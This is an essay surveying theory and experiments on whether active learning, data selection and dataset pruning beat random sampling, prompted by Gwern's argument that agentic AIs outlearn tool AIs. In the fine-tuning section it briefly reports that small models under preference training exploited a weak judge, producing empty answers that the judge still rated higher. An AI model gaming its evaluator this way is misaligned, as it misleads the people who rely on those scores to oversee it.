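# Does active learning and data selection beat random sampling at scale?

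## What is the claim, and what does learning theory say about it?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model helps choose its own training examples. In the usual method, called random sampling or passive learning, the training procedure draws uniformly from a large set of examples, regardless of the model's current state. An active learner starts from the same set, called the pool, but uses the model's current state to select which examples a person labels next or which ones the model trains on next. The field developed around problems where unlabeled examples are cheap but labels are expensive, such as medical scans that only a specialist can read.

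In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that AIs that take actions ("Agent AIs") will beat AIs that only answer questions ("Tool AIs"), even at learning, because choosing data is itself a kind of action. Most data points lie far from any decision boundary, the line at which a classifier's answer flips. The model already predicts these points well, so another one adds almost nothing, while a single example from an unfamiliar region may add a great deal. Gwern therefore expects an image classifier that trains on selected parts of its dataset to beat one trained on random images. A classifier that can request particular kinds of image should do better, and one that can search the web for the most informative image should do better still. Gwern includes making new examples from old ones in the same progression. The essay also gives a short proof that an agent with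 enough data to learn when to hold back can match any tool and sometimes exceed it, since the agent can always decline to act or act at random.

Gwern is inconsistent about what the agent gains. Early in the essay, Gwern says it will get better results with less computation and less data. Near the end, Gwern concedes that sample efficiency "can be better or worse", since the extra machinery also uses up data, and that training may need much more computation. Gwern's remaining claim is that the agent's final performance will be better, by a margin that probably widens as hardware and datasets grow.

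In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) likened language models to forklifts, which lend strength to a driver without having aims of their own. Replying to Gwern in a comment under the post, Barak accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he disagreed about where their ability comes from. For turning computation into intelligence, he wrote, it is "hard to beat training for predictions on static data". He said that in systems like GPT-3.5, 99.9% of the computation went into next-word prediction, with a light adapter on top. Nobody can take trillions of gradient steps by having a model act and then wait for a reward.

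These positions conflict less than they seem to. Waiting for a reward is a serious drawback for a learner that must act in the world to get each example, but a learner that picks among documents already on disk doesn't have to wait and needs only computation to score them.

### Who chooses, and what counts as better

Several practices go under the name of data selection, and in most of them the chooser is not the model that does the learning.

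| Practice | What happens | Usual chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Training draws uniformly from the pool | Nobody |
| Active learning | The model's current state determines the next examples to label or train on | The learner |
| Data pruning | A procedure scores every example once and discards some; training starts from scratch on the rest | Often another model, trained beforehand |
| Filtering | Rules or a trained classifier remove documents from a web-scale pool before pretraining | A filter designed by people |
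| Synthetic data | A model writes or rewrites the training examples | Often another model |

Only active learning tests Gwern's claim directly, because the model selects its own training data. If engineers write a filter that removes spam pages and the resulting model improves, the improvement comes from the engineers' choices.

"Better" also has at least four meanings. A method can need fewer labels, which matters when people must supply them. It can need fewer training steps, or less total compute, including the compute used for selection. Or it can reach a better final result from a fixed pool, however long the training takes. A method that improves one of these may not improve the others. For example, suppose a learner scores ten candidates for every one it trains on. If running the model on an example takes one unit of compute, training on it takes roughly three. The learner then uses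 thirteen units per training example where random sampling uses three, so it must cut the number of steps more than fourfold to save any compute.

Learning theory measures the efficiency of active learning almost exclusively by the number of labels an algorithm needs. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines label complexity as the number of calls to whoever supplies the labels, and uses it as the main measure of an algorithm's performance. For a language model, the label is the next word, which the text already contains. A theorem about labels therefore applies to this training only indirectly, through the number of examples the model has to process.

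### A threshold on a line

In the standard example, which the figures in Gwern's essay are based on, points lie evenly between 0 and 1. Points to the right of an unknown threshold are labeled 1, points to the left are labeled 0, and the learner has to find the threshold.

When the points to label are chosen at random, only the nearest labelled point on either side of the threshold helps locate it. After n labels the typical spacing is about 1/n, so an error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels. An active learner can instead request the midpoint's label, discard the half that the label rules out, and repeat. Ten labels shrink the interval to 1/1,024 of its original length. In general, the number of labels falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε), where ε is the target error and "order" means ignoring constant factors. Gwern takes this result from a 2010 survey by Burr Settles and calls it a toy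 problem.

Active learning saves only labels. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, the pool must still contain points that close to it, so it needs roughly 1,000 unlabelled points, of which the learner asks for the labels of about ten. A teacher who knew the threshold could convey it with two labelled points, one just to either side. Gwern mentions such "machine teaching" in the same passage as active learning, but choosing those two points requires knowledge that the learner lacks.

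### Why the gain depends on the problem

Gwern's short proof has an exact counterpart for labels. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, observe that an active learner can always request the labels of the first n examples and hand them to a passive algorithm. So the best active method never needs more labels than the best passive one, though the number it saves varies enormously.

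Adding one dimension is enough to eliminate the exponential gain. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, place n points along a convex curve in the plane, so that a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. If exactly one point has the label 1, a learner that can only query these points may have to check them all. In the worst case it needs on the order of 1/ε labels, as random sampling does. More generally, when labels are free of noise, learning from a pool can achieve exponential gains for every distribution if and only if Hanneke and Yang's "star number" is finite for the class of classifiers. The star number is the size of the largest set of points where, for some classifier in the class, changing its label on any single point gives the labels of another classifier in the class.

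A learner that can invent its own points avoids this problem. It can ask about places in the plane where no data lie and locate the line much as bisection locates a threshold, so the number of labels it needs is again of order log(1/ε). This is the best theoretical support for the top rung of Gwern's ladder, where the system creates data. Wang and Dughmi also give the traditional objection that invented inputs may be unnatural or hard for a person to interpret. For some problems, inventing points does not help either. An interval of unknown position and width is just as hard to find with invented points, because it can be arbitrarily narrow.

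In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, Sharma (2026) studies how far a large pool of unlabelled examples can replace examples the learner invents. For flat boundaries through the origin, a pool learner can need a number of labels that grows only with log(1/ε), provided the data cover every direction (or its opposite) and are not concentrated on any flat slice through the origin. However, the pool may have to be very large. In three or more dimensions, for any number of unlabelled examples fixed in advance, some distribution that meets both conditions forces the learner back to order 1/ε labels. Even when the data are spread uniformly, Sharma's procedure inspects a number of examples exponential in the dimension, so it is a poor choice if inspecting examples is the main expense.

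These worst cases are compatible with a more favorable theorem. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) shows that, without noise, any passive algorithm can be turned into an active one that needs asymptotically fewer labels for every nontrivial target and distribution. The theorem holds the target fixed as ε shrinks, while the worst-case analysis lets the target change with ε. In the interval example, it takes about 1/w random labels to hit an interval of width w, and two bisections then find its ends. If w is fixed at 0.1, that comes to about ten labels plus a logarithmic number, far fewer than random sampling needs when ε is small. If w shrinks along with ε, the search for the first hit uses nearly all the labels, because the learner can't choose useful queries until it has found a point inside the interval.

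### What noisy labels do

Plain bisection works poorly when answers can be wrong. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of error, all ten are right only about 35% of the time, and an early mistake permanently confines the search to the wrong half.

In the general case, which theorists call the agnostic setting, the best classifier available to the learner has error rate η, and the question is how many labels it takes to get within ε of that rate. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, cite Matti Kääriäinen's 2006 result that for any class of classifiers there is a distribution on which every active learner needs on the order of η²/ε² labels. They strengthen this bound to dη²/ε², where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. On the same distribution, random sampling needs on the order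 of dη/ε² labels.

The proof puts most of the probability on one point whose label is obvious and spreads the rest over d − 1 points whose labels are like tosses of slightly biased coins. The learner must work out the more likely label for most of these d − 1 points. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the more likely label comes up about 58% of the time at each point, and detecting so small a bias takes on the order of 100 labels per point, however the learner chooses which points to query. An active learner's only advantage is that it can skip the point whose label is obvious.

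With those values, and ignoring constants and d, the formulas give about 100 labels for active learning and 1,000 for random sampling. In the construction, 24% of random draws land on a coin, so the saving there is closer to fourfold than tenfold. The table compares these results with the noiseless threshold. In the noisy columns, η = 0.1 and ε is the error beyond the unavoidable 10%.

| ε | Random, no noise | Bisection, no noise | Random, noisy | Active, noisy |
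|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 14 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Active learning's advantage over random sampling grows as the target error ε shrinks, provided the labels have no noise. At a noise rate of η, the advantage stays at a factor of 1/η, which is larger for cleaner labels, but both methods eventually need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε².

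A lower bound does not show that any algorithm attains it. The label bounds for earlier general methods included an extra factor, such as the "disagreement coefficient", which measures how much of the data the still-plausible classifiers label differently. Where that factor was large, the guaranteed advantage over random sampling could vanish. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed the factor from the leading term, the part of the label count that dominates as ε shrinks. That term is now always smaller than the passive one, by a factor proportional to η, for every class of classifiers. The "always" in the title refers to the number of labels requested, and the result does not guarantee an exponential gain or any saving in computation.

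Not all noise behaves like the coins in the lower bound. If every label's probability of being wrong stays well below one half, a bisecting learner can ask about several neighbouring points and take the majority answer, which preserves the exponential gain on the threshold problem. Hanneke and Yang also show that active learning always needs asymptotically fewer labels in the worst case under Tsybakov noise, a standard model that limits how much of the data has nearly coin-toss labels. In other problems, the labels may not be random at all, and the classifier may be too crude to fit them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) suggests that active learning may have a significant advantage there, based on a special case with only two candidate classifiers, but leaves the general question open. Much practical work may be closer to this setting with non-random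 labels, since annotators agree on the label of a clear photograph of a cat.

A proof that a good active learner exists also may not provide a practical way to build one. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that some early algorithms could settle on the wrong classifier even with unlimited labels, because the examples the learner chose no longer resembled the data as a whole. Methods that avoided this problem typically had to enumerate every candidate classifier, which is generally infeasible. They instead propose requesting each label with some probability p, which is higher where the remaining candidates disagree more, and weighting each labeled example by 1/p so that the weighted sample matches the original data on average.

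They tested a simplified version with decision trees on five standard datasets, where it requested between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error was lower than that of a passive learner with all the labels on two datasets and slightly higher on three. But the comparison doesn't include a passive learner trained on an equally small random sample, so it doesn't show how much of the saving in labels came from choosing them and how much random sampling would also have achieved.

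## Does active learning beat random sampling for deep networks?

Active learning with a neural network usually runs as a loop. People label a small random set of examples, and a network trains on them. The network then scores every example in the unlabeled pool, people label the batch with the highest scores, and training starts again on the enlarged set. This repeats until the labeling budget runs out. Retraining a deep network after every label would take too long, so a batch often contains thousands of examples. Unlike bisection, a learner that requests 2,500 labels at once can't use each label to choose the next example.

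Most scoring rules rely on uncertainty, diversity or a mix of the two. Uncertainty sampling picks the examples with the least certain predictions. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is highest when every class is equally likely. Another is the "variation ratio", the share of networks in a group that don't predict the most common label. If three out of five networks label an image "cat" and the other two don't, the ratio is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Diversity sampling picks examples that are spread across the unlabeled pool. The core-set method, for example, repeatedly picks the example whose nearest labeled neighbor is farthest away, with distances measured between the network's internal representations of the images.

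### Re-tests on image classification

By 2019, many papers had reported that active learning beat random sampling on standard image datasets. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) re-ran several of these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each run started with 5,000 labels and added 2,500 per round, up to 20,000. Without data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image, such as flipped or cropped ones), every active method clearly beat random sampling, the best by 3.2 percentage points. With augmentation, accuracy rose sharply for all methods, and the active methods finished within 0.4 points of one another. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best active method beat random sampling by 1.4 points without augmentation. With augmentation, some active methods did worse than random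 sampling.

The unlabeled images were more useful for training than for choosing what to label. Semi-supervised learning also trains on unlabeled images, for instance by pushing the network to give the same answer for two altered copies of one image. With 5,000 random labels, it nearly matched the active methods' results with 20,000. Adding active selection to semi-supervised learning gained at most 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and the selection method that achieved this gain struggled to match random sampling on CIFAR-100. Mittal's team also tried a task that takes more labeling work, in which annotators outline every object in a photograph, using about 33 clicks per image. Uncertainty sampling led by 1.1 points there, but no active method beat random sampling once semi-supervised training was added.

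Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, looked at how much of active learning's reported advantage was noise. They trained 25 models per method, using five random initializations for each of five starting sets. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 1 to 2.5 points, about as large as many published gains, and no active method differed significantly from random sampling.

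Munjal's team also found that earlier papers had compared their methods with weak baselines. The table compares the accuracy of random sampling on CIFAR-10 reported in two well-known active-learning papers with the accuracy the team measured under similar settings. The active-learning method VAAL picks the images that look least like those already labeled. For the last row, the team used stronger regularization to limit overfitting, by randomly distorting images and averaging the network's weights over several points in training.

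| Random sampling on CIFAR-10 | 10% labeled | 20% labeled | 30% labeled | 40% labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported in the VAAL paper | 61.4% | 68.2% | 72.3% | 76.0% |
| As reported in the core-set paper | 60% | 68% | 71% | 74% |
| Munjal and colleagues | 69.5% | 77.3% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| Munjal and colleagues, stronger regularization | 79.9% | 86.2% | 88.4% | 89.7% |

With better regularization, accuracy reached 86.2% with 20% of the data labeled, compared with 82.6% without it and with 40% labeled. Regularization helped random samples as much as actively selected ones, and the differences between methods became negligible.

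Some gains depended on training details unrelated to data selection. In one test, VAAL beat random sampling by 75.7% to 74.1% when the network was trained with the Adam optimizer. With plain stochastic gradient descent, both did better, but random sampling led by 80.1% to 79.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, both active methods kept small leads of at most 1.3 points with the stronger regularization, though Munjal and colleagues had the resources for only one run there.

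### Why chosen batches disappoint, and where they help

At the start of active learning, the network scoring the examples has seen very few labels, so its scores are least reliable when each label matters most. Mittal and colleagues found that no active method consistently beat random sampling with budgets of 250 labels per round on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100. They speculate that selection makes the labeled set unrepresentative, and that this harm outweighs the benefit of labeling interesting examples. Active learning for deep networks usually labels only the top-ranked examples, so most of the pool has no chance of selection, and the weighting that Beygelzimer and colleagues proposed can't correct for that.

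High uncertainty can also be a sign of a blurred image, an outlier or a wrong label. The most uncertain examples often resemble one another, so training on a batch of them may help little more than training on one.

Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*, studied this redundancy on eight regression problems, most of them from science and engineering, such as predicting a yacht hull's drag from its shape. Each run started with 80 labels and added 40 at each of 50 steps. The team varied only the size of the random pool that the 40 came from, between 2 and 64 times the batch size. A small pool offers little choice, while in a very large one the highest-scoring points cluster together. No single pool size worked best across problems, and a user with a new problem can find a good one only by using up labels. Eight of the eleven active methods did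 worse than random sampling on some problems at some pool sizes.

The other three always did at least as well as random sampling, and often substantially better. All of them favor points far from those already labeled. GSx uses only this distance, spreading its points across the input space and ignoring the network's predictions. Its success is evidence for even coverage, but gives little support to Gwern's idea that a model should direct its own learning. The other two also use the model, combining distance with the network's predicted outputs or with disagreement among several networks.

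Labels for problems like these can be hard to obtain. One problem is to predict how a structured material reflects light, and each label originally took one to two minutes of electromagnetic simulation. Another used data from wind-tunnel tests. To make thousands of trials practical, Ren and colleagues replaced these sources with fast models fitted to existing data, so the savings are in labels produced by those models. The problems also have at most 14 input variables, and a space that small is much easier to cover evenly than the space of photographs.

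### Fine-tuning language models

A language model learns a lot in pretraining, which may leave less for well-chosen fine-tuning examples to add. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with online direct preference optimization, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and training makes the preferred one more likely. The active version selected the prompts with the most uncertain answers, then the pairs of answers for which the model's own implied scores differed most. The random version drew pairs uniformly. Both versions had the same labeling budget, and the judges were also models.

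The team measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before preference training. On harmlessness, with a strong open reward model as judge, random selection scored 77%, 61% and 74% on three models of up to 3 billion parameters, and active selection scored 73%, 62% and 73%. With GPT-5-mini as judge, random selection scored higher on all three, once by 85% to 66%. Active selection also showed no clear benefit for a 7-billion-parameter model tested on general instructions. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time, about three minutes, might be worthwhile if it reduced the number of labels people had to provide, but these results show no such reduction.

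Active selection did help when training was unstable. With two of the weaker judges, some runs of the small model Gemma-2B collapsed under random selection, as the model learned to exploit the judge and lost its general abilities. In one collapsed run, all sixteen test answers ended up empty even as the judge's preference for the model kept rising. With these two judges, average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 and 12.4 points under random selection, but by at most 0.4 points under active selection. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern with one judge. Each average covers only three runs, so one or two collapses account for most of the gap.

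Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests and answers. The answers already exist, so selection mainly decides which of them to use. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared six selection methods with five random draws, each of 10,000 examples, from pools of about 440,000 and one million. Across two models and both pools, no method beat the best random draw by as much as one point, and several did worse than the worst draw. One of the six, DiverseEvol, is a proper active learner that retrains and selects again each round. It took five to seven days on eight high-end GPUs, and its scores were mostly within the random range. Selecting across clusters of similar examples improved most of the methods that ranked by quality. A cruder rule, choosing by length within such clusters, beat all five random draws on Llama3-8B but not on Qwen2-7B.

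In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found one method that kept its advantage as the data pool grew. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from 5.8 million. The table shows average scores on those tasks.

| Selection method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
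| Highest loss under the base model | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD (how little the question helps predict the answer) | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| GTR (similarity under a separate embedding model) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Choosing the highest-loss examples, which is close to uncertainty sampling, did worse with a larger pool, perhaps because a larger pool contains more extreme outliers. RDS+ starts with a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions for the target tasks. It runs these and every candidate through the model to be trained, then picks the candidates whose internal representations are most similar to those of the samples.

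When Ivison's team selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, RDS+ scored 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 50.8 for training on the whole pool. Scoring millions of candidates takes the same compute however few the method keeps, so RDS+ gave better results for the same total compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more.

RDS+ uses the learner's representations, but it selects data only once, before training, and people supply sample questions to guide the selection. Its performance depends heavily on those questions. In a test with a newer model and pool, RDS+ scored 76.1 with questions from the target tasks, compared with 74.7 for random selection. With questions from an unrelated chat benchmark, it scored 67.3.

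### Selecting during training when labels are free

Pretraining has no annotators to pay, so the main cost is computation. A learner can score a large batch of candidates at each step, train on some of them and discard the rest. Gwern's claim has its best experimental support in this setting.

Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, score each candidate by its "learnability", an idea from earlier work. The score is the learner's loss (its prediction error) on an example minus the loss of a reference model that has already finished training. Suppose a batch contains these three photographs:

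| Photograph | Learner's loss | Reference model's loss | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat the learner already recognizes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| A dog with the wrong label | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| A clear picture of an unfamiliar bird | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Selecting for high loss would pick the mislabeled dog, and selecting for examples that are easy for the reference model would pick the cat. The learnability score is highest for the bird, which the learner hasn't learned yet but evidently can. The method draws examples with probability proportional to the exponential of the score, so the bird would have about a 79% chance of being drawn first.

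On JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million labeled images, choosing high-loss examples barely improved on random sampling. Choosing by learnability cut the number of training updates by about a third, but scoring with full-size models used more compute than it saved. The method scores two candidates for each one it keeps, and each candidate needs a pass through both the learner and the reference model. With full-size models, scoring adds 4 units of compute to the 3 needed to train on each example kept, so the learner would need 57% fewer updates to break even, not counting the compute used to train the reference model.

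ClassAct, the team's image-classification method, avoids this by scoring with two small models, a reference model and a stand-in for the learner that trains alongside it. When the scoring models used 47 times less compute than the learner, the number of updates still fell by 26%. Scoring models that used about twelve times as much compute as these reduced updates by 31%. By the paper's formula, total compute with the smaller scoring models is about 2.35 units per example instead of 3, a saving of 22%.

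Evans and colleagues report up to 46% fewer updates for ClassAct and up to 25% less total computation, including the computation used for selection. Larger scoring models save more updates but take more compute to run. The saving in compute also depends on the learner being much larger than its scorers. For a mid-sized learner, ClassAct saved 17 to 18% of updates but only 2 to 3% of compute.

ActiveCLIP, a version for models that match images with captions, needed 51% fewer updates than random sampling on ALIGN, a noisy set of 1.6 billion image-caption pairs. The choice of reference model made a large difference. The learner reached the baseline's ImageNet accuracy with 23% fewer updates when the reference was trained on ALIGN itself, and with 48% fewer when the reference was trained on a smaller, cleaner dataset. With that second reference, the reduction was only 16% when the learner also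 trained on the cleaner dataset, which suggests that much of the benefit on ALIGN came from avoiding bad data.

*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to whole batches. An image-caption model learns by picking out each image's caption from the others in the batch, so how useful a pair is depends on the rest of the batch. The paper's method, JEST, builds a batch of 32,768 pairs in 16 steps, rescoring the remaining candidates after each step based on the pairs already chosen. When JEST kept one candidate in ten, training on 0.67 billion examples matched training on 3 billion randomly sampled ones.

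The largest compute savings are relative to SigLIP, a leading image-caption model trained on 40 billion examples. The best version of JEST did better than SigLIP on average after 4 billion examples, with 23% of the compute. Flexi-JEST, a version that scores images at low resolution, also did slightly better than SigLIP, with 11% of the compute. Its low-resolution scores are reliable only if the learner also trains on some low-resolution images. Without that training, selection did worse than random sampling.

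These figures are the number of training examples times the compute per example, so they appear to leave out training the reference model. Each billion examples used to train a reference model of the same size would add about 2.5 percentage points, but the saving would still be large.

The learner's own state contributes to these results. As JEST discarded more of the candidates, learnability scores worked better than scores from the reference model alone. The reference model also could not replace the final learner, because it did worse than a model trained on the broad web dataset on six of eight tasks and better on the other two.

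However, JEST relies on people to define good data. Its reference model learns from a small set of image-text pairs that have passed strict filters for text quality, image quality and how well the two match. JEST then uses that model's scores to favor similar examples when training the learner. It improved on random sampling by 2.7% when the reference model was trained on 100 million of these pairs, but by 0.3% when it was trained on about a billion loosely filtered pairs.

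## Can pruning a dataset beat power-law scaling?

JEST and ClassAct score new candidates throughout training, but data pruning does all its scoring before training starts, usually with a different model. It is therefore at best an indirect test of whether a learner can direct its own training. Pruning is more directly relevant to Gwern's starting point, that most examples in a random sample add almost nothing.

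In many areas of machine learning, error falls as a fixed power of the number of training examples, so cutting the error by a given factor requires multiplying the amount of data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) write in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that going from 3% error to 2% can take ten times as many examples. They argue that good pruning can turn this power law into an exponential, in which each equal addition of data cuts the error by the same factor. If 1,000 examples halved the error, the next 1,000 would halve it again.

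### Pruning with a probe model

The theory behind this claim uses a perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Each example x is a list of N random numbers. A fixed "teacher" perceptron labels the examples without error, and a "student" perceptron is trained to recover the teacher's weights from labeled examples. The student's error depends only on the angle between its weights and the teacher's. At an angle of 18°, it misclassifies 18/180, or 10%, of new examples.

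Pruning a pool of P examples takes four steps:

1. Train a "probe" perceptron briefly on the whole pool.
2. Compute each example's margin, y(J·x), where y is the label and J is the probe's weights. A large margin means that the example lies far from the probe's boundary on the correct side, so it is easy. A small margin means that it is hard.
3. Keep the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins.
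4. Train a new student to completion on those fP examples.

When the probe matches the teacher exactly, which examples to keep depends on the pool's size relative to N. With a small pool, it is better to keep the easiest examples, and keeping the hardest does worse than keeping random ones. Easy examples show roughly which way the boundary runs, while a student that sees only a few hard ones overfits. With a large pool, it is better to keep the hardest, because the student easily learns the rough direction and hard examples locate the boundary more precisely.

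Keeping the same fraction f gives no lasting advantage. If f stays at 20%, the error first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, but then returns to the power law of random sampling, where error is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

The fraction of examples kept, f, has to shrink as the pool grows for the error to keep falling exponentially. Under random sampling, each new example gives the student less information than the one before. With increasingly harsh pruning, the information per example levels off at 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, and the error falls at least exponentially in the number kept. This is more than the one bit a yes-or-no label can carry because the probe's choice of examples already reflects where the true boundary lies.

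Anyone who had such a probe would not need to train a student, so this version of the theory is closer to machine teaching than to active learning. In the limit, a student could recover the teacher perfectly from very few examples if they all lay at exactly the right distance from the boundary, but Sorscher and colleagues point out that this would take an infinitely large pool.

A real probe is less accurate, so the examples nearest its boundary may be far from the teacher's. If the probe is at an angle of 10° from the teacher, which corresponds to an error rate of 5.6%, keeping less than 24% of a large pool gives no further benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%. Once pruning reaches the limit, power-law scaling returns. For small angles the limit is proportional to the angle, so extending the exponential improvement requires an increasingly accurate probe as well as a larger pool.

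### Tests on images

Sorscher and colleagues tested these predictions with standard image networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They scored each CIFAR-10 and SVHN image with EL2N, the average size of the errors that ten briefly trained networks make on it. They scored ImageNet images by "memorization", which measures how much more likely a network is to label an image correctly if that image was in its training set.

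On CIFAR-10, the better strategy shifted from easy to hard examples as the pool grew. On all three datasets, error fell faster than the power law when the pool was larger and the pruning harsher. The team trained 300 additional networks on SVHN to trace the best achievable error, and an exponential fit the results much better than a power law. Error on SVHN also depended on the quality of the probe, staying above a power-law limit when the probe was trained for 4 epochs and falling below it when the probe was trained for 40. The pools were no larger than the datasets themselves, so the experiments cover only a short stretch of the curve and can't show how far the exponential continues.

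The team then compared pruning metrics on ImageNet. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Training on the full dataset gave 90.8%.

| How the images were ranked | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Memorization | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| EL2N, one network | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
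| Uncertainty of a large group of networks | 90.4 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Number of ten varied models that get the image wrong | 89.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Distance from a typical image (no labels) | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |

Most metrics that had worked on small datasets did poorly here. Using the best of them to discard about 20% of the images barely lowered accuracy, but discarding 20% at random lowered it by only about one point. Accuracy also varied by about half a point between repeated training runs, so many of the differences in the table are too small to rank the metrics. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many uninformative images, which may leave less for pruning to remove.

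To get these results, the team had to correct for class imbalance. Every metric removed far more images from some classes than from others, because nearly all the images in some classes look easy. This lowered accuracy, so the team kept at least half as many images in each class as an even cut would have left.

The last row of the table is the team's own metric, which needs no labels. A network that has learned from unlabeled images converts each image into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups the images into 1,000 clusters. Images near the center of a cluster count as easy, and those far from any center count as hard. This metric did about as well as memorization until only 70 to 80% of the data remained, and it took much less computation. Apart from random choice, it is also the only metric in the table that could reduce the number of labels needed, since the others need a label for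 every image before they can discard any.

Fine-tuning datasets could be pruned much further. A network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well after fine-tuning on 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it, and sometimes better. The network had presumably learned in pretraining most of what the other 90% would have added.

### What the exponential leaves out

The exponential scaling is measured only against the number of examples in the final training run. Keeping 1,000 examples takes a pool of 2,000 if f, the fraction kept, is 50%, and a pool of 100,000 if f is 1%. Someone has to collect and score the whole pool, and most metrics also require labeling it.

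Scoring can use up all the compute that pruning saves. For CIFAR-10, the team trained ten probes for 20 epochs each, or 200 passes over the full dataset. The final networks trained for 200 epochs, so scoring alone took about as many passes as training on everything. In the fine-tuning experiment, the probes made 20 passes over the full dataset, while fine-tuning on all of it would have taken 10. A single probe may be enough, since on ImageNet one network's EL2N scores worked about as well as an average over twenty. Otherwise, scoring is worthwhile only if many models reuse the pruned dataset, as Sorscher and colleagues propose with "foundation datasets".

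It is also unclear how much training time pruning saved on ImageNet. According to one appendix, the networks in the scaling experiments took the same number of steps however many images remained, which would save no training time. According to another, the number of epochs was fixed, so a smaller dataset meant fewer steps. In a separate test with 20% of ImageNet removed by the label-free metric, accuracy was 90.2% with proportionally fewer steps and 90.5% with the full number, which suggests that the choice has little effect on accuracy.

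### Why harsh pruning can fail

Exponential scaling depends on keeping a smaller and smaller fraction of the pool, and Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that pruning by score stops working when that fraction is small. They tested three scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, based on gradient size, uncertainty and estimated distance to the decision boundary. When 30% or less of the data remained, all three generally did worse than random pruning, although the boundary score came close to it in one setting.

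A score with a fixed cutoff discards whole regions of the data, and collecting more examples doesn't bring them back. Noisy labels make this worse. In a region where 95% of examples have the label 1 and 5% have the label 0, a model that predicts these probabilities correctly makes a small error on each 1 and a large error on each 0. If pruning keeps the examples with the largest errors, only the 0s remain, and a model trained on them learns to predict 0 where 1 is far more likely. Ayed and Hayou observed this reversal in a simple simulation, even though they used the true model to compute the scores.

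Ayed and Hayou prove that for sufficiently large networks, pruning with any continuous score that depends on noisy labels never reaches the best possible result if it keeps less than some fraction of the data, even when the data is unlimited. Random pruning does reach it. This is compatible with the perceptron theory, which assumes labels without noise. When Ayed and Hayou trained a small network on clean labels with a flat boundary, the gradient score beat the power law, but it failed on curved and noisy problems. Their image experiments computed the scores after only one or five epochs, compared with 20 for Sorscher's CIFAR-10 probes, so weak probes may explain part of the failure there.

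Adding some random examples helps. Suppose the budget is 50% of the pool, with 45% chosen by score and 5% drawn at random from the 55% that the score rejected. Each random example counts 11 times in training, so together they represent everything rejected. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the same kind of correction for active learning. In the simulation, it matched random pruning's error with a half to a third of the data at moderate cutoffs, but random pruning was still better when only 10% remained. On images, the corrected scores could beat random pruning if the random share was well chosen, though not always by a significant margin.

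### Label quality and small reasoning datasets

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, added label quality to the theory. In their model, one linear classifier labels the training data, another prunes it, and either may differ from the truth. They simulated small and large datasets, each with good and poor labels. Keeping just the hard examples beat training on everything only when the dataset was large and the labels were good.

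When the labels are poor but the pruner is accurate, keeping the easy examples works best. A labeler whose boundary is slightly tilted errs mostly near the true boundary, where the hard examples are. The best choice also switched between easy and hard examples on ImageNet, where a network both labeled the images and chose which to keep. Keeping easy images worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. This comparison varies the amount of data and the quality of the labels together, so it can't separate their effects.

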